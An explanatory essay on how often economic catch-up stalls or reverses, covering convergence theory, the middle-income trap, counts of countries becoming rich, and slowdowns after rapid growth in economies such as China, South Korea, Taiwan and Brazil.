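# How often technological and economic catch-up stalls or reverses, and what that says about AI leadership

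## What catching up, stalling and base rates mean

Catch-up is the process in which a country, company or technology programme closes the gap with a leader. Economists have studied it mainly through national income and productivity, where the records are longest. Weapons programmes, semiconductor makers and, more recently, AI developers have also tried to catch up with leaders. Anyone forecasting whether today's AI leaders will keep their lead can begin by counting how often followers that gained fast on a leader went on to catch up.

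The frontier is the best performance anyone has reached at a given date, whether measured by income per person, the quality of a product or the ability of an AI model. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) follows the usual practice of using the United States as the frontier for income. A follower catches up while its gap to the frontier shrinks. It stalls if the gap stops shrinking before it closes, and reverses if the gap widens again after a period of catch-up. It overtakes when it passes the leader and becomes the new frontier. A country can stall or reverse while still getting richer. If American income per person grows by 2% a year, a country that had been catching up stalls when its own income per person also grows by 2%, and reverses when it grows by 1%.

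### Reaching a standard, matching a leader, passing a leader

"Arrival" can mean several things, and a country can achieve one without coming close to the others. The least demanding is reaching a fixed standard, of which the World Bank's high-income line is the best-known example. The Bank set the line at $6,000 per person in 1987 prices and has since raised it only for inflation, according to its *How are the income group thresholds updated?* Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the current line as $14,375. In figures republished by Human Progress, China's income per person was $14,230 in 2025, $145 below the line.

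Matching a leader is harder, because the leader keeps growing. Knowledge Ecology International's *The World Bank definition of “high income” has slipped, in relative terms* (2013) gives the 2012 high-income line as $12,616 and American income per person as $50,124, so the line was about 25% of the American level. For 2025 the International Monetary Fund projected American output per person at $89,599, according to Statistics Times' *GDP per capita of United States* (2026), which puts the current line at about 16%. (Income and output per person differ slightly, but not enough to affect the comparison.) A country that kept pace with the line over those thirteen years would have kept its high-income label while falling from a quarter of the American level to less than a sixth. China can therefore be very close to "high income" and still, according to a 2024 World Bank estimate quoted by Business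 Insider, be more than ten years away from one-quarter of American income per person.

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, pointed out that the simple theory of catch-up predicts smaller differences between countries but no change of leader. Yet the United States overtook Britain. In the estimates Abramovitz used, British output per hour of work fell from 114% of the American figure in 1870 to 100% in 1890 and 81% in 1913. Abramovitz's explanation was that the most promising technology of the period favoured large markets and used a great deal of capital and raw material in place of labour, and the United States had more of all three than Britain or the rest of Europe. A follower can overtake the leader if it is better suited to the next stage of a technology, but there is no obvious reason why borrowing alone would let it do so.

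### Two measures of the same gap

The relative level is the follower's performance divided by the leader's. The lag is the number of years since the leader stood where the follower stands now. If the leader grows at a constant rate g and the follower is L years behind, then the leader has multiplied its income by exp(gL) since it was at the follower's present level. The relative level R is therefore

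R = exp(−gL), which gives L = ln(1/R) / g.

For income, 2% a year is a good value for g. Jones finds that American output per person has grown at close to that rate since 1870, and the figures in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* (2026) give growth of about 1.9% a year between 2021 and 2025. The table converts some relative levels into years and, for comparison, includes a frontier that grows much faster.

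| Follower's relative level | Lag if the frontier grows 2% a year | Lag if the frontier grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 years | 0.5 years |
| 75% | 14 years | 1.4 years |
| 50% | 35 years | 3.5 years |
| 25% | 69 years | 6.9 years |
| 16% | 92 years | 9.2 years |

A follower at half the leader's level can be a generation behind or only a few years behind, depending on how fast the leader is moving. This is one reason analysts of AI, where the frontier moves quickly, tend to give the gap in months.

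The same algebra shows how fast a follower catches up. If the follower grows at rate f and the leader at rate g, the follower's lag changes by 1 − f/g years every year. When the leader grows at 2%, a follower growing at 4% shortens its lag by one year every year. If it starts at half the leader's level, it catches up in about 35 years. At 6% growth, it needs about 17. If the follower doesn't grow, its lag increases by one year every year.

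Reversals look more serious in years than in percentages. British output per person fell from 81.3% of the American level in 2016 to 71.6% in 2026, according to figures from interest.co.nz (2026). That took Britain from about 10 years behind to about 17, because its output per person grew as much in that decade as America's usually does in less than four years. Japan fell from 86% in the 1990s to 63% in 2026, or from roughly 8 years behind to 23. These conversions to years assume a steady American growth rate.

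They also depend on how one converts yen or pounds into dollars. Market exchange rates swing from year to year and don't account for rent or a haircut costing less in some countries than in others. Purchasing power parity (PPP) conversion corrects for these price differences. Its unit is the international dollar, which buys as much in any country as a US dollar buys in the United States (Our World in Data, 2026). The British and Japanese figures above are in PPP terms, while the World Bank's income groups use market exchange rates averaged over three years (Our World in Data, *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*). Averaging smooths the swings but doesn't correct for price differences. A country can therefore cross the high-income line, or miss it, partly because of its exchange rate.

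### Why followers can grow faster, and why the advantage fades

Copying usually costs less than inventing. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995) built a model on this idea in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*. In the model, discoveries in the leading economies set the world's long-run growth rate, and followers narrow the gap by imitating them. Copying becomes more expensive as a follower advances, so the follower's growth slows.

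Investment also earns more in a poor economy, other things being equal, because an extra machine adds more output where workers have few machines than where they have many. *Economic Growth and Convergence across the United States* (1990), an earlier paper by the same two economists, looked for this effect in American states since 1840. The poorer states gained on the richer ones, but so gradually that the standard theory fits only if the returns to extra capital fall very slowly.

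Abramovitz connected the two ideas with an example about ageing equipment. When a leader replaces a twenty-year-old machine that was the best available when it was installed, it gains twenty years of technical progress. A follower's machine of the same age was already out of date when it was installed, so the follower gains more by replacing it with the best current model. These gains shrink as the follower's equipment becomes more modern, which is why Abramovitz called the process "self-limiting".

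Jones reports that each year countries tend to close about 2% of the logarithmic gap between their current income and the income that their own investment, schooling and institutions can support. If that supported income equals the leader's, catch-up slows as a country gets closer, even when nothing goes wrong. A country at 25% of the leader's income would grow about 2.8 percentage points a year faster than the leader, but at 50% it would grow only 1.4 points faster, and at 75% only 0.6. It would take about 35 years to go from 25% to 50%, and after another 35 years it would have reached only about 71%.

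Many countries are heading for a level below the leader's, and their catch-up stops there. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* found strong evidence that technology spreads from leaders to followers, but it also found long-run differences in productivity due to geography and institutions. Whether Western Europe stopped short of the frontier depends on the measure. Its output per person stayed at roughly 75% of the American level from 1980 to about 2010, but Jones points out that its output per hour is much closer to the American figure and that Europeans work fewer hours.

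Abramovitz also doubted the simple theory, arguing that backwardness helps only a country with enough "social capability", meaning the education, firms, banks and openness to new competitors needed to use borrowed technology. Abramovitz conceded that no one knows how to measure this, which is a serious weakness in a theory meant to predict who will catch up. Social capability may also grow as a country modernises, so the follower's advantage may last longer than the simple theory predicts. But if entrenched interests erode it, catch-up can slow while the country is still well behind the leader.

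To find out which of these forces is at work in a given country, economists use growth accounting, which splits output growth into its sources:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour input + growth of total factor productivity.

Here α is the weight of capital in production, commonly about one third, and labour input allows for education as well as hours. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. If capital grows by 9%, labour input by 1.5% and output by 6%, capital accounts for 3 points, labour for 1 and TFP for the remaining 2. Economists often interpret TFP as technology and efficiency, but because it is a residual, it also includes any errors in the other terms. Jones attributes 2.0 of the 2.5 points of annual growth in American output per hour between 1948 and 2013 to TFP,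 using a variant of the identity that counts the investment induced by TFP as part of its contribution. The split matters for a follower because growth that comes mainly from accumulating capital runs into diminishing returns, while TFP growth does not face that particular limit.

### Counting the outcomes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred, and the reference class is the set of cases treated as comparable. Suppose that 40 economies grew fast for a decade and 10 of them went on to match the leader. The base rate is 25%. If 15 of the 40 had good schools at the start and 8 of those 15 matched the leader, the rate for fast-growing economies with good schools is 53%. If we add to the original 40 another 60 economies that never grew fast and never matched the leader, the rate for all 100 is 10%. All three figures are correct. The right one for a forecast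 depends on which cases resemble the one at hand, and that resemblance has to be tested separately.

Published findings on catch-up have depended on which countries were counted. Baumol (1986), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, found a "remarkable convergence" of productivity among industrialised market economies between 1870 and 1979, but not among less developed countries. Abramovitz used the same historical estimates for 16 rich countries and found a rank correlation of −0.97 between productivity in 1870 and growth over the next 109 years. Almost without exception, the further behind a country began, the faster it grew. But Abramovitz called the sample biased, since every country in it had already succeeded at modern growth. Jones's more recent data show the same contrast. Among countries that belonged in 1970 to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, starting income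 accounts for about 75% of the variation in growth from 1960 to 2011. Among 100 countries worldwide, poorer ones grew no faster than richer ones, and 14 ended the period poorer than they began. Dowrick and DeLong conclude that successful convergence has been much more the exception than the rule.

Even in Abramovitz's favourable sample, the follower countries on average made no net gain on the United States in more than a century, although they became much more like one another.

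The time window can matter as much. In Abramovitz's data, the correlation between starting level and later growth was −0.92 for 1950 to 1979, but +0.48 for 1938 to 1950, when war hit the poorer countries harder, and only −0.13 for 1973 to 1979. Dowrick and DeLong list Argentina, along with Soviet Russia and colonial Ghana, among the economies that showed signs of closing the gap between the wars, so a study that ended in the 1930s might have counted it as a success. In Jones's series from 1870 to the present, Argentina loses a great deal of ground. Even a couple of years can change how close a country appears to be. Figures in the South China Morning Post's *China has yet to join the ‘rich country’ club* put China $144 short of the high-income line in 2021 and $1,248 short in 2023. The gap grew because China's income in dollars barely rose while the line went up by $1,150. By 2025 the shortfall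 was back to $145.

Then there is the definition of success. In Jones's 100 countries, 8 had more than 80% of American income per person in 1960 and 13 did in 2010, a net gain of five out of the 92 that started lower, or about 5%. Put the bar at 40% and the number above it rises from 23 to 32, a net gain of nine out of 77, or about 12%. (These are net figures. Some countries may have fallen below a bar while others crossed it, so the number that crossed upwards could be larger.)

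When the standard is fixed, the count can include countries that did not grow into their new category. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) attributes two of the six moves up an income group in July 2026 largely to better statistics. Jordan's statisticians found that its economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought, and a census cut Togo's estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its income per head. A critic at the Center for Global Development, a research institute, objects that many countries will naturally cross a threshold fixed in real terms, and that the significance of crossing it is unclear. Another analysis from the Center sets its thresholds relative to the world median income instead, and counts a country as rich at twice that median, or $24,000 in PPP terms. This threshold rises as the world gets richer, but it still compares a country with the world median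 rather than with the leader.

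## Middle-income economies and how many became rich

Economists and officials often warn of a middle-income trap, in which countries get stuck partway to prosperity. The usual evidence is a count of how many economies with middling incomes in some past year later became rich. For the past half-century, different estimates of that share range from one in eight to two in three.

### How the term spread

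World Bank economists Indermit Gill and Homi Kharas introduced the term "middle-income trap" in a 2007 report, *An East Asian Renaissance*. In *Re-examining the Middle-Income Trap Hypothesis (MITH)*, Han and Wei (2017) found that the report used the phrase only once, in a section heading, and did not define it.

Other people gave the phrase "middle-income trap" their own meanings. In 2009 one economist wrote that Malaysia was caught in the trap, and another that Vietnam was in danger of falling into it. Both seem to have meant that a country grows very fast while poor and then slows abruptly at middle income. Malaysia's prime minister was using the phrase in speeches by mid-2009, and Chinese officials drafting their next five-year plan debated whether it applied to China. By March 2016 a Google Scholar search for the phrase returned about 3,680 articles.

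In *The Middle-Income Trap Turns Ten*, Gill and Kharas (2015) wrote that their phrase "middle-income trap" had stood for "the absence of a satisfactory theory" as much as for an observed pattern, and that economists still had no reliable account of how countries get from middle to high income. With hindsight, Gill and Kharas would have paid more attention to demography and entrepreneurship. By 2024 Gill was the World Bank's chief economist, and the trap was the subject of the bank's *World Development Report 2024*.

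The phrase "middle-income trap" still covers several claims. It can mean that few middle-income countries become rich, or that the step from middle to high income is harder than the step from low to middle. It can also mean that something keeps a country at a particular fraction of the American income level, even as its people get richer. *Relative Income Traps* (2016) argues that most of the literature has looked at absolute incomes and overlooked this last possibility. The Eurasian Development Bank (2025) compared the definitions in use and found that they differ widely on how many countries are trapped and which ones.

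### Two counts and why they differ

In a much-quoted count, the World Bank's *China 2030* (2012) found that 13 of the 101 economies that were middle-income in 1960 had become high-income by 2008: Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Ireland, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Puerto Rico, Mauritius and Equatorial Guinea. The Bank's 2024 report found that 34 economies have moved from middle to high income since 1990 and that 108 are still middle-income.

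To compare the two, suppose that every economy in a pool of N has the same chance of becoming rich in any decade. If k of them do so within T years, that chance is

p = 1 − (1 − k/N)^(10/T).

If 13 of 101 economies escaped over 48 years, p is about 3%. The simplest pool for the later count is 34 + 108 = 142 economies over some 33 years, which gives about 8%. Most of this nearly threefold difference in the escape rate comes from how the Bank counted.

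The chart behind the 2012 count plots each economy's income as a percentage of the American level in 1960 and again in 2008. To move up, an economy's income had to grow faster than American income. The 2024 count uses the Bank's fixed high-income line, which falls relative to American income as America grows.

Han and Wei also used a fixed threshold, American income in 1960 ($15,220 in 2005 PPP dollars), and found that 27 of the 41 economies they classed as middle-income in 1960 had passed it by 2011. If American income grew by 2% a year over that period, the threshold fell from 100% of American income in 1960 to about 36% in 2011.

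Their pool was also narrower, because it left out 63 economies that they classed as low-income in 1960. With those included, 104 of the 107 economies in their data were not yet rich in 1960, and at least 27 of the 104, or 26%, had passed the fixed bar by 2011. That share is twice the one in *China 2030*, which used a pool of about the same size and nearly the same period. The comparison is rough because the two pools don't contain exactly the same economies, but it suggests that switching from a relative bar to a fixed one about doubles the success rate, and that leaving out the poorest starters then raises it from 26% to 66%.

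| Count | Economies at the start | Became rich | Period | Bar | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, 2012 | 101 | 13 | 1960–2008 | Relative to the US | 3% |
| World Bank, 2024 | 142 | 34 | 1990–2023 | Fixed | 8% |
| Han and Wei, all not yet rich | 104 | At least 27 | 1960–2011 | Fixed | At least 6% |
| Han and Wei, middle-income only | 41 | 27 | 1960–2011 | Fixed | 19% |

Testing whether escape from middle income became more common after 1990 requires the same income thresholds in both periods. *Middle-Income Transitions* (Felipe, Kumar and Galope, 2014) applies one set to 124 economies, chosen from 10,080 candidates because it best reproduced the World Bank's own income groups. By its count, the number of high-income economies rose from 4 in 1960 to 23 in 1990 and 33 in 2013. That is a net gain of 19 in thirty years, from a starting pool of 51 middle-income economies,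 and then of 10 in twenty-three years, from a pool of 54. The chance of escape therefore fell from about 14% a decade before 1990 to about 9% a decade afterwards.

Felipe and colleagues left out the successor states of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, and economies of fewer than a million people. The Bank's 34 include seven of those states and about ten economies with fewer than 300,000 people, including Guam, Gibraltar and the Isle of Man. Together these make up about half the total.

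Countries that entered the middle-income group late, by contrast, pull the Bank's rate down. China joined the group in 1997 and India in 2007, but the pool of 142 includes both as if each had had 33 years to get out. If 30 of the 142 arrived too late to have had a real chance, the rate for the rest would be about 10% a decade.

The 34 economies that became rich may tell us little about other countries. According to the World Bank (2024), more than a third of them benefited from either integration into the European Union or newly discovered oil. Without those economies, at most 22 of 130 became rich, or between 5% and 6% a decade. The 34 also have a combined population of under 250 million, compared with 6 billion in today's middle-income countries. By population, about 4% of the pool became rich. If China alone also became rich, that figure would rise to roughly a quarter.

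These totals give little information about countries that slip back. China Daily (2020) reported that Argentina became a high-income country in 2017 but that the Bank later reclassified it. By the thresholds of Felipe and colleagues, Kuwait fell out of the high-income group in 1981 and Qatar in 1985, and neither returned until 2005. Equatorial Guinea and Mauritius, both among the 13 successes of 2012, are missing from the 34.

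The choice of cases can also make a count look encouraging. Yicai Global's *China's Path to High-Income Status* reports that 10 of 16 countries with similar incomes in 2000 crossed the high-income line within 19 years. The article was meant to compare countries that succeeded with countries that did not, so 10 out of 16 isn't a base rate.

### The argument for a trap

*China 2030* gives the standard explanation. A poor country can grow quickly by moving workers from farms, where they produce little, into factories that use foreign technology and pay low wages. Eventually it runs out of underemployed farm workers and wages rise. Its exports then cost too much to compete with those of poorer countries, but its firms can't yet compete with rich countries on innovation. Felipe and colleagues object that this is almost a tautology, since a country that could already compete on innovation would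 not be middle-income.

The 2024 report recommends a sequence of three strategies. Low-income countries should concentrate on investment. Lower-middle-income countries should add "infusion", which means bringing in foreign technology and spreading it through the economy. Upper-middle-income countries should then add innovation. On this view, a country gets stuck if it relies on investment for too long or tries to innovate before it has learned to use existing technology.

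In 2019 output per worker in middle-income countries averaged 21% of the American level. The World Bank calculates that it would have been 71% if these countries had differed from the United States only in physical and human capital. They therefore produced about 30% (21/71) as much as the United States would have with the same capital and skills, a productivity gap that more investment can't close.

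Imam and Temple (2024), in *At the Threshold*, found a similar pattern when they estimated how often countries move up or down relative to others in capital, human capital and TFP. Countries tended to move up in human capital and in capital relative to output, but not in relative TFP, at least from an intermediate level. Since TFP is the part of growth closest to technology, this is a serious point in favour of some kind of trap. Imam and Temple themselves conclude that escape can take many years, not that it never happens.

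The 2024 report relies more heavily on another fact, that the median income of middle-income countries has stayed below a tenth of the American level since the 1970s. This is less persuasive than it sounds. If the group's membership is updated over time, countries that become rich leave and poorer ones join, so the median can stay flat while individual countries catch up. The report's chart limits this problem by using definitions from 1978, but those definitions set the middle-income threshold at just over $250 per person a year, so the group includes some very poor countries.

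Exchange rates matter too. Türkiye's output per person is under 15% of the American level at market rates but nearly 50% in PPP terms.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil

South Korea is the report's main example of success. Its income per person rose from under $1,200 in 1960 to about $33,000 in 2023, an average of a little over 5% a year. In the 1960s the government raised public investment and encouraged private investment. In the 1970s and 1980s it gave firms tax credits for the royalties they paid on foreign technology, and family-owned conglomerates copied what they could, mostly from Japan. Samsung, once a noodle-maker, learned to make television sets under licence from the Japanese companies Sanyo and NEC.

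As the Korean firms caught up, the foreign companies that had been teaching them became less willing to help, and the government moved its support towards research. Korean spending on research and development rose from 0.5% of output in 1980 to 1.6% in 1990, while the country was still middle-income. The average Korean worker produced 20% as much as an American one in 1980 and more than 60% as much by 2019. If American productivity grew by 2% a year, Korea went from about 80 years behind to about 25.

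Taiwan took a similar route slightly earlier. The economist Justin Lin, in Xinhua's *China to become high-income country by 2025* (2019), puts Taiwan at 21% of American output per person in 1975 and South Korea at the same level in 1977. Taiwan had crossed the World Bank's high-income line by 1990. It too began with borrowed technology. A government-backed institute licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA in 1976, and Taiwanese chipmakers grew out of that programme. The International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025 put Taiwan's output per person above nine-tenths of the American level in PPP terms, but only around two-fifths at market exchange rates.

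Lin's comparison also included Japan in 1951 and Singapore in 1967, and Lin used it to argue that China, which reached 21% in 2008, still had great potential. But every earlier economy in the comparison became rich, so it doesn't show how many others reached 21% and then stalled.

Brazil is the report's example of failure. In 1980 its workers were 40% as productive as American workers, twice the Korean figure, but by 2018 they were only 25% as productive. Over that period, Brazil's productivity grew about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than America's, while Korea's grew about 2.8 points faster. Brazil had previously been catching up, so this was a reversal rather than a stall.

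The World Bank faults Brazil for trying to skip the stage of borrowing technology from abroad. In 2001 the government put a 10% tax on payments for foreign intellectual property and used the money to subsidise innovation at home. Brazilian firms applied for many more patents, but these were low-quality and irrelevant to world markets.

The tax may well have been a mistake, but it came 21 years into the period, so it can't explain the whole decline. A few countries also can't show that the order of the three strategies matters. Testing that would require counting how often countries succeeded after taking the steps in different orders. Poland and Chile, the report's other success stories, also borrowed heavily from abroad before they innovated, but the Bank picked them because they had succeeded.

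### Testing for a trap

If middle-income countries face a special obstacle, they should be less likely to move up than poor countries. Economists test this with a transition table, which records what share of the countries in each income group at the start of a decade had moved to each of the other groups by the end. Applying the table repeatedly shows where countries would eventually end up if the odds never changed.

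Im and Rosenblatt (2013), in *Middle-income traps*, used this method on data for 1950 to 2008. Han and Wei report that the paper found no support for a trap with either absolute or relative incomes.

Han and Wei's own tables, for 1960 to 2010, support this. With fixed income thresholds, 30% of upper-middle-income countries became high-income in a decade and the other 70% stayed in that group. Half the upper-middle-income countries would move up within two decades, compared with three decades for the low-income group and four for the very poorest. If these rates continued, every country would eventually become rich by the standards of America in 1960.

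They then measured income relative to the United States. Countries below 16% of the American level had an 8% chance of moving up a group in a decade, compared with 15% for countries between 16% and 36% and 22% for those between 36% and 75%. The chance of moving up thus rises with income, which is the opposite of what a middle-income trap implies. Part of the pattern comes from how the groups are defined, because the bottom one has no lower limit and many of its members are far below 16%. But that doesn't affect the comparison between the two middle groups.

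The long-run result changes more when incomes are measured relative to the United States. Only a third of countries end up above 75% of the American level, and the rest stay below it permanently. Using the same method, the authors find that every country gets rich in absolute terms but that most never come close to the leader. The relative result is the useful one for judging who will match or overtake a leader.

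Felipe and colleagues instead measured how long countries take to move up between income levels. Among economies that completed each step, the median time was 55 years from lower-middle to upper-middle income and 15 years from there to high income. Most of that difference arises because the first step requires multiplying income by 3.6 and the second by only 1.6. Even so, the median times imply that growth sped up as countries got richer, from about 2.3% a year on the first step to 3.2% on the second.

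Many of today's rich countries were slow to leave the lower-middle-income group. The Netherlands took 128 years, from 1827 to 1955, while Japan took 35 and Israel 19. Most economies that entered the group after 1950 and later left it passed through faster than earlier entrants, and China took 17 years. In 2013, 10 of 39 lower-middle-income economies and 4 of 15 upper-middle-income ones had already spent longer in their group than the median time.

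These medians include only countries that completed the transition. Peru, South Africa and Namibia had been lower-middle-income since at least 1950 and were still there in 2013, so the medians exclude them. The medians therefore don't measure how likely a country is to escape. In the same data, immobility was worst among the poorest countries. Thirty-five of the 124 economies were low-income in every year from 1950 to 2013, and 30 of those are in sub-Saharan Africa.

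Bulman, Eden and Nguyen (2017), in *Transitioning from Low-Income Growth to High-Income Growth*, tested the reasoning behind the middle-income trap more directly. They found that the factors associated with growth differ between poor and rich countries, as the World Bank's sequence assumes, but they found no stagnation at any particular middle-income level. They concluded that a country may need to change its strategy as it develops, but may still be able to do so smoothly.

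By a stricter definition, a country is trapped if its income tends to return to the same fraction of the leader's after good or bad years. Research described by the World Economic Forum (2016) found very few countries whose incomes had behaved this way.

All this is strong evidence against a general barrier that stops middle-income countries, but weaker evidence against a trap that catches some of them. A transition table assigns every country in a group the same odds, so a 22% chance could come from a group where every country climbs slowly or one where a few climb fast and the rest never move.

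Measuring over long periods can also hide declines. Argentina's income per person, in 1990 international dollars, was $8,206 in 1980, $6,433 in 1990 and $8,581 in 2000. Han and Wei count its record from 1950 to 2000 as progress because income was higher at the end. But if American income per person grew by 2% a year, Argentina's fell by about 30% relative to America's between 1980 and 2000.

Han and Wei also looked for what separates fast-growing countries from slow-growing ones in the same group. Among middle-income countries, the best predictors of growth were a large working-age population, an unbalanced sex ratio, macroeconomic stability and financial development. They explain the sex ratio's role by arguing that families with sons work and save more when brides are scarce. They caution that these predictors may not be causes. Still, the results suggest that a forecast for one country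 should depend more on its circumstances than on its being middle-income.

### Have poorer countries been catching up since 1990?

Among the 100 countries Jones studied, poorer countries did not generally grow faster than richer ones between 1960 and 2011. Two groups of economists have argued that this pattern changed partway through, which a comparison over the whole period can hide.

Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found that poorer countries had been slowly catching up with richer ones since the mid-1990s, mainly because growth sped up in the developing world rather than because it slowed in rich countries. They also found that middle-income countries had grown faster than either poor or rich ones since the mid-1980s, and they called the debate about the middle-income trap anachronistic.

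Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found a trend towards convergence from about 1990 and actual convergence from about 2000. They gave more weight to slower growth at the frontier than Patel and colleagues did. They also found that poorer countries' policies, institutions and education had become more like those of rich countries.

Both papers rest on a simple regression:

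growth of country i = a + b × log(starting income of country i) + error.

If b is negative, poorer countries grow faster on average. Acemoglu and Molina (2021), replying to Kremer and colleagues, objected that the equation leaves out lasting differences between countries, such as geography and political history. They replaced the single constant a with a separate one for each country, and then found no clear shift towards faster convergence in recent decades.

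With a separate constant for each country, b measures how quickly a country returns to its own usual path, which helps economists judge whether the old obstacles to growth have weakened. In the simple version, b shows whether poor countries are gaining on rich ones, which is more relevant to a base rate of catch-up. Acemoglu and Molina's objection still matters for forecasting, because if the obstacles remain, the good years after 2000 may not be a guide to later ones.

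The convergence was also slow. If countries close 1% of the gap each year, they take about 70 years to halve it. According to the World Bank, average annual income growth in middle-income countries fell from 5% in the 2000s to 3.5% in the 2010s. If those rates are per person and American income per person grows 2% a year, a country at a tenth of the American level would need about 77 years to catch up at 5% growth and about 154 years at 3.5%. Business Insider reported World Bank estimates that, on 2024 trends, Indonesia would take nearly 70 years and India 75 to reach even a quarter of the American level.

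## How long rapid growth lasts, and China's record since 2013

China grew faster than most middle-income economies ever do, so other very fast growers are a closer comparison. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, measured how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next. Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2013), in *Growth Slowdowns Redux*, looked at when fast-growing economies slowed and what those economies had in common. Both teams applied their results to China, and their forecasts can now be checked against more than ten years of data.

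### How well one decade predicts the next

Pritchett and Summers calculated the growth of output per person in up to 142 countries for each decade from 1950 to 2010. The correlation between countries' growth in adjacent decades was only 0.24 to 0.36. It would have been close to 1 if fast growers had stayed fast and slow growers had stayed slow. Squaring the actual correlations shows that growth in one decade explains only 6% to 13% of the variation between countries in the next. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, the correlation was about zero. Correlations between twenty-year periods, which smooth out booms and recessions, were only slightly higher, at 0.26 to 0.46.

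This pattern is regression to the mean. A country's growth in a given decade depends partly on lasting strengths and partly on temporary ones, such as high export prices or a credit boom. The fastest growers have usually had more than their share of temporary help, so they tend to slow down afterwards. As a formula:

expected growth = m + ρ × (past growth − m)

Here m is the average growth rate across countries, and ρ measures how much of a country's lead over that average persists. Extrapolating recent growth means assuming that ρ is 1. Pritchett and Summers' estimates of ρ for adjacent decades range from about 0.2 to 0.4. If m is 2% and ρ is 0.3, a country that grew at 9% a year in one decade should grow at about 4% a year in the next.

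American income has also grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run, so a country whose growth fell back to that average would stop catching up.

Extrapolation works well for countries already growing at close to the average rate. Danish income per person grew by 1.9% a year between 1890 and 1916, and projecting that rate forward from 1910 predicts income per person in 2010 to within about 1%.

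Pritchett and Summers point out that geography, culture and institutions change slowly. If these determined how fast countries grow, growth rates would be stable too. They suggest that such features influence how rich a country is more than how fast it grows in any one decade. Much of the difference between rich and poor countries comes from years when economies shrink. Countries with incomes of $2,000 to $5,000 grew by 5.4% in the years when they grew, compared with 3.9% in rich countries. But their economies shrank in a third of all years, about twice as often as those of rich countries, and the falls were twice as large.

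### What happened after very rapid growth

Pritchett and Summers split each country's record into episodes wherever its growth rate changed sharply, and found 28 episodes in which output per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, but this is weak evidence of how long rapid growth usually lasts, because their method allows no episode shorter than eight years and seven of the 28 were still under way when the data ended in 2010.

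Of the 21 rapid-growth episodes that had finished, 19 ended in a slowdown. The exceptions were South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991, where growth became faster. In the median case, growth fell by 4.65 percentage points, and the median growth rate in the following episode was 2.1%.

Countries varied widely around that median. After nine of the 19 slowdowns, output per person still grew by more than 2% a year, fast enough to gain on the United States if the US grew at its usual pace. After the other ten, it grew more slowly or, in Jordan, Gabon and Ecuador, fell. A very fast-growing country that slowed down therefore had about an even chance of continuing to catch up.

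The 19 slowdowns took place in 18 countries, because Malaysia had two. Nine of the 18 are high-income today: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Ireland, Portugal, Greece, Cyprus and Chile. That is half, compared with about a quarter of the economies in the World Bank's count since 1990. Very rapid growth seems to improve a country's odds of becoming high-income considerably, although some of the nine, such as Ireland, were already fairly well off when their rapid growth began.

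Pritchett and Summers also compared the risk from growing fast with the risk from being middle-income. A country with China's 2011 income and an average growth rate had a 4.5% chance of a slowdown in or around any given year. Raising its income to $20,000, roughly the riskiest level, increased the chance to 5.7%. Keeping its income the same but giving it China's growth rate increased the chance to 14.4%. If there is a middle-income trap, it adds little to the risk that any very fast-growing country faces.

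### Slowdowns in countries that became rich

Eichengreen and colleagues count a slowdown when a country meets three conditions:

- Its output per person grew by at least 3.5% a year over the previous seven years.
- Growth over the next seven years was at least 2 percentage points lower.
- Its output per person was above $10,000 in 2005 PPP dollars.

Leaving out oil exporters, growth fell by 3.6 points on average. An earlier version of the study, *When Fast Growing Economies Slow Down* (Eichengreen, Park and Shin, 2011), found that growth fell from 5.6% to 2.1%. Total factor productivity's contribution to growth fell from 3.0 points to 0.1, which accounted for more than four-fifths of the drop. Capital's contribution fell only from 2.4 points to 1.8. The paper attributes the productivity decline to fading gains from moving farm workers into industry and from importing technology.

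A country can have a slowdown in this sense and still become rich. The list includes Japan, Singapore, Austria and Norway, and even the United States in 1968. On average, countries had reached two-thirds of the leader's income when they slowed, and Norway's income in 1998 was about a fifth higher than the leader's. South Korea qualifies in 1989 because its growth fell from 8.8% to 6.7%, which was still more than three times the usual American rate.

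The table combines growth rates from Pritchett and Summers with incomes from Eichengreen and colleagues. The relative incomes at the time of the slowdown are approximate because they are calculated as if American income grew steadily between 1968 and 2007.

| Economy | End of very rapid growth | Growth before and after | Share of US level at the time | Latest share of US level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
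| Japan | 1970 | 9.0%, then 3.4% | 65% | 63% (2026) |
| Singapore | 1980 | 7.9%, then 4.2% | 60% | Over 80% (2024, market exchange rates) |
| South Korea | 1991 | 8.4%, then 4.4% | 40% | Over 60% (2019, output per worker) |
| Taiwan | 1994 | 6.8%, then 3.5% | 50% | Over 90% (2025) |

All four kept gaining on the United States for years after they slowed. Japan reached 86% of the American level in the 1990s before falling back. Growth can pick up again decades later. The IMF expected Taiwan's economy to grow 10.7% in 2026 because of demand for AI chips, according to *IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

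But these are among the most successful cases. Mexico slowed in 1981 at about the same relative level as South Korea did ten years later, and its output per person then shrank by 2.9% a year for seven years. Very rapid growth in Malaysia and Thailand ended in the mid-1990s. In 2024 they were still upper-middle-income countries, at $11,670 and $7,120 per person, compared with $74,750 in Singapore, according to BusinessWorld.

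Eichengreen and colleagues found that slowdowns clustered at two income levels, $10,000 to $11,000 and $15,000 to $16,000, and concluded that growth may slow in steps. The lower cluster may be partly an artefact of the third condition, which only admits countries with incomes above $10,000. A country that was already slowing when it passed that level would show up in the lower cluster. Data revisions also changed which countries met the condition. Austria in 1960 and Mexico in 1980 joined the list because new estimates put them just above $10,000, while the 1990s slowdowns in Malaysia and Chile dropped off because their revised incomes were below it.

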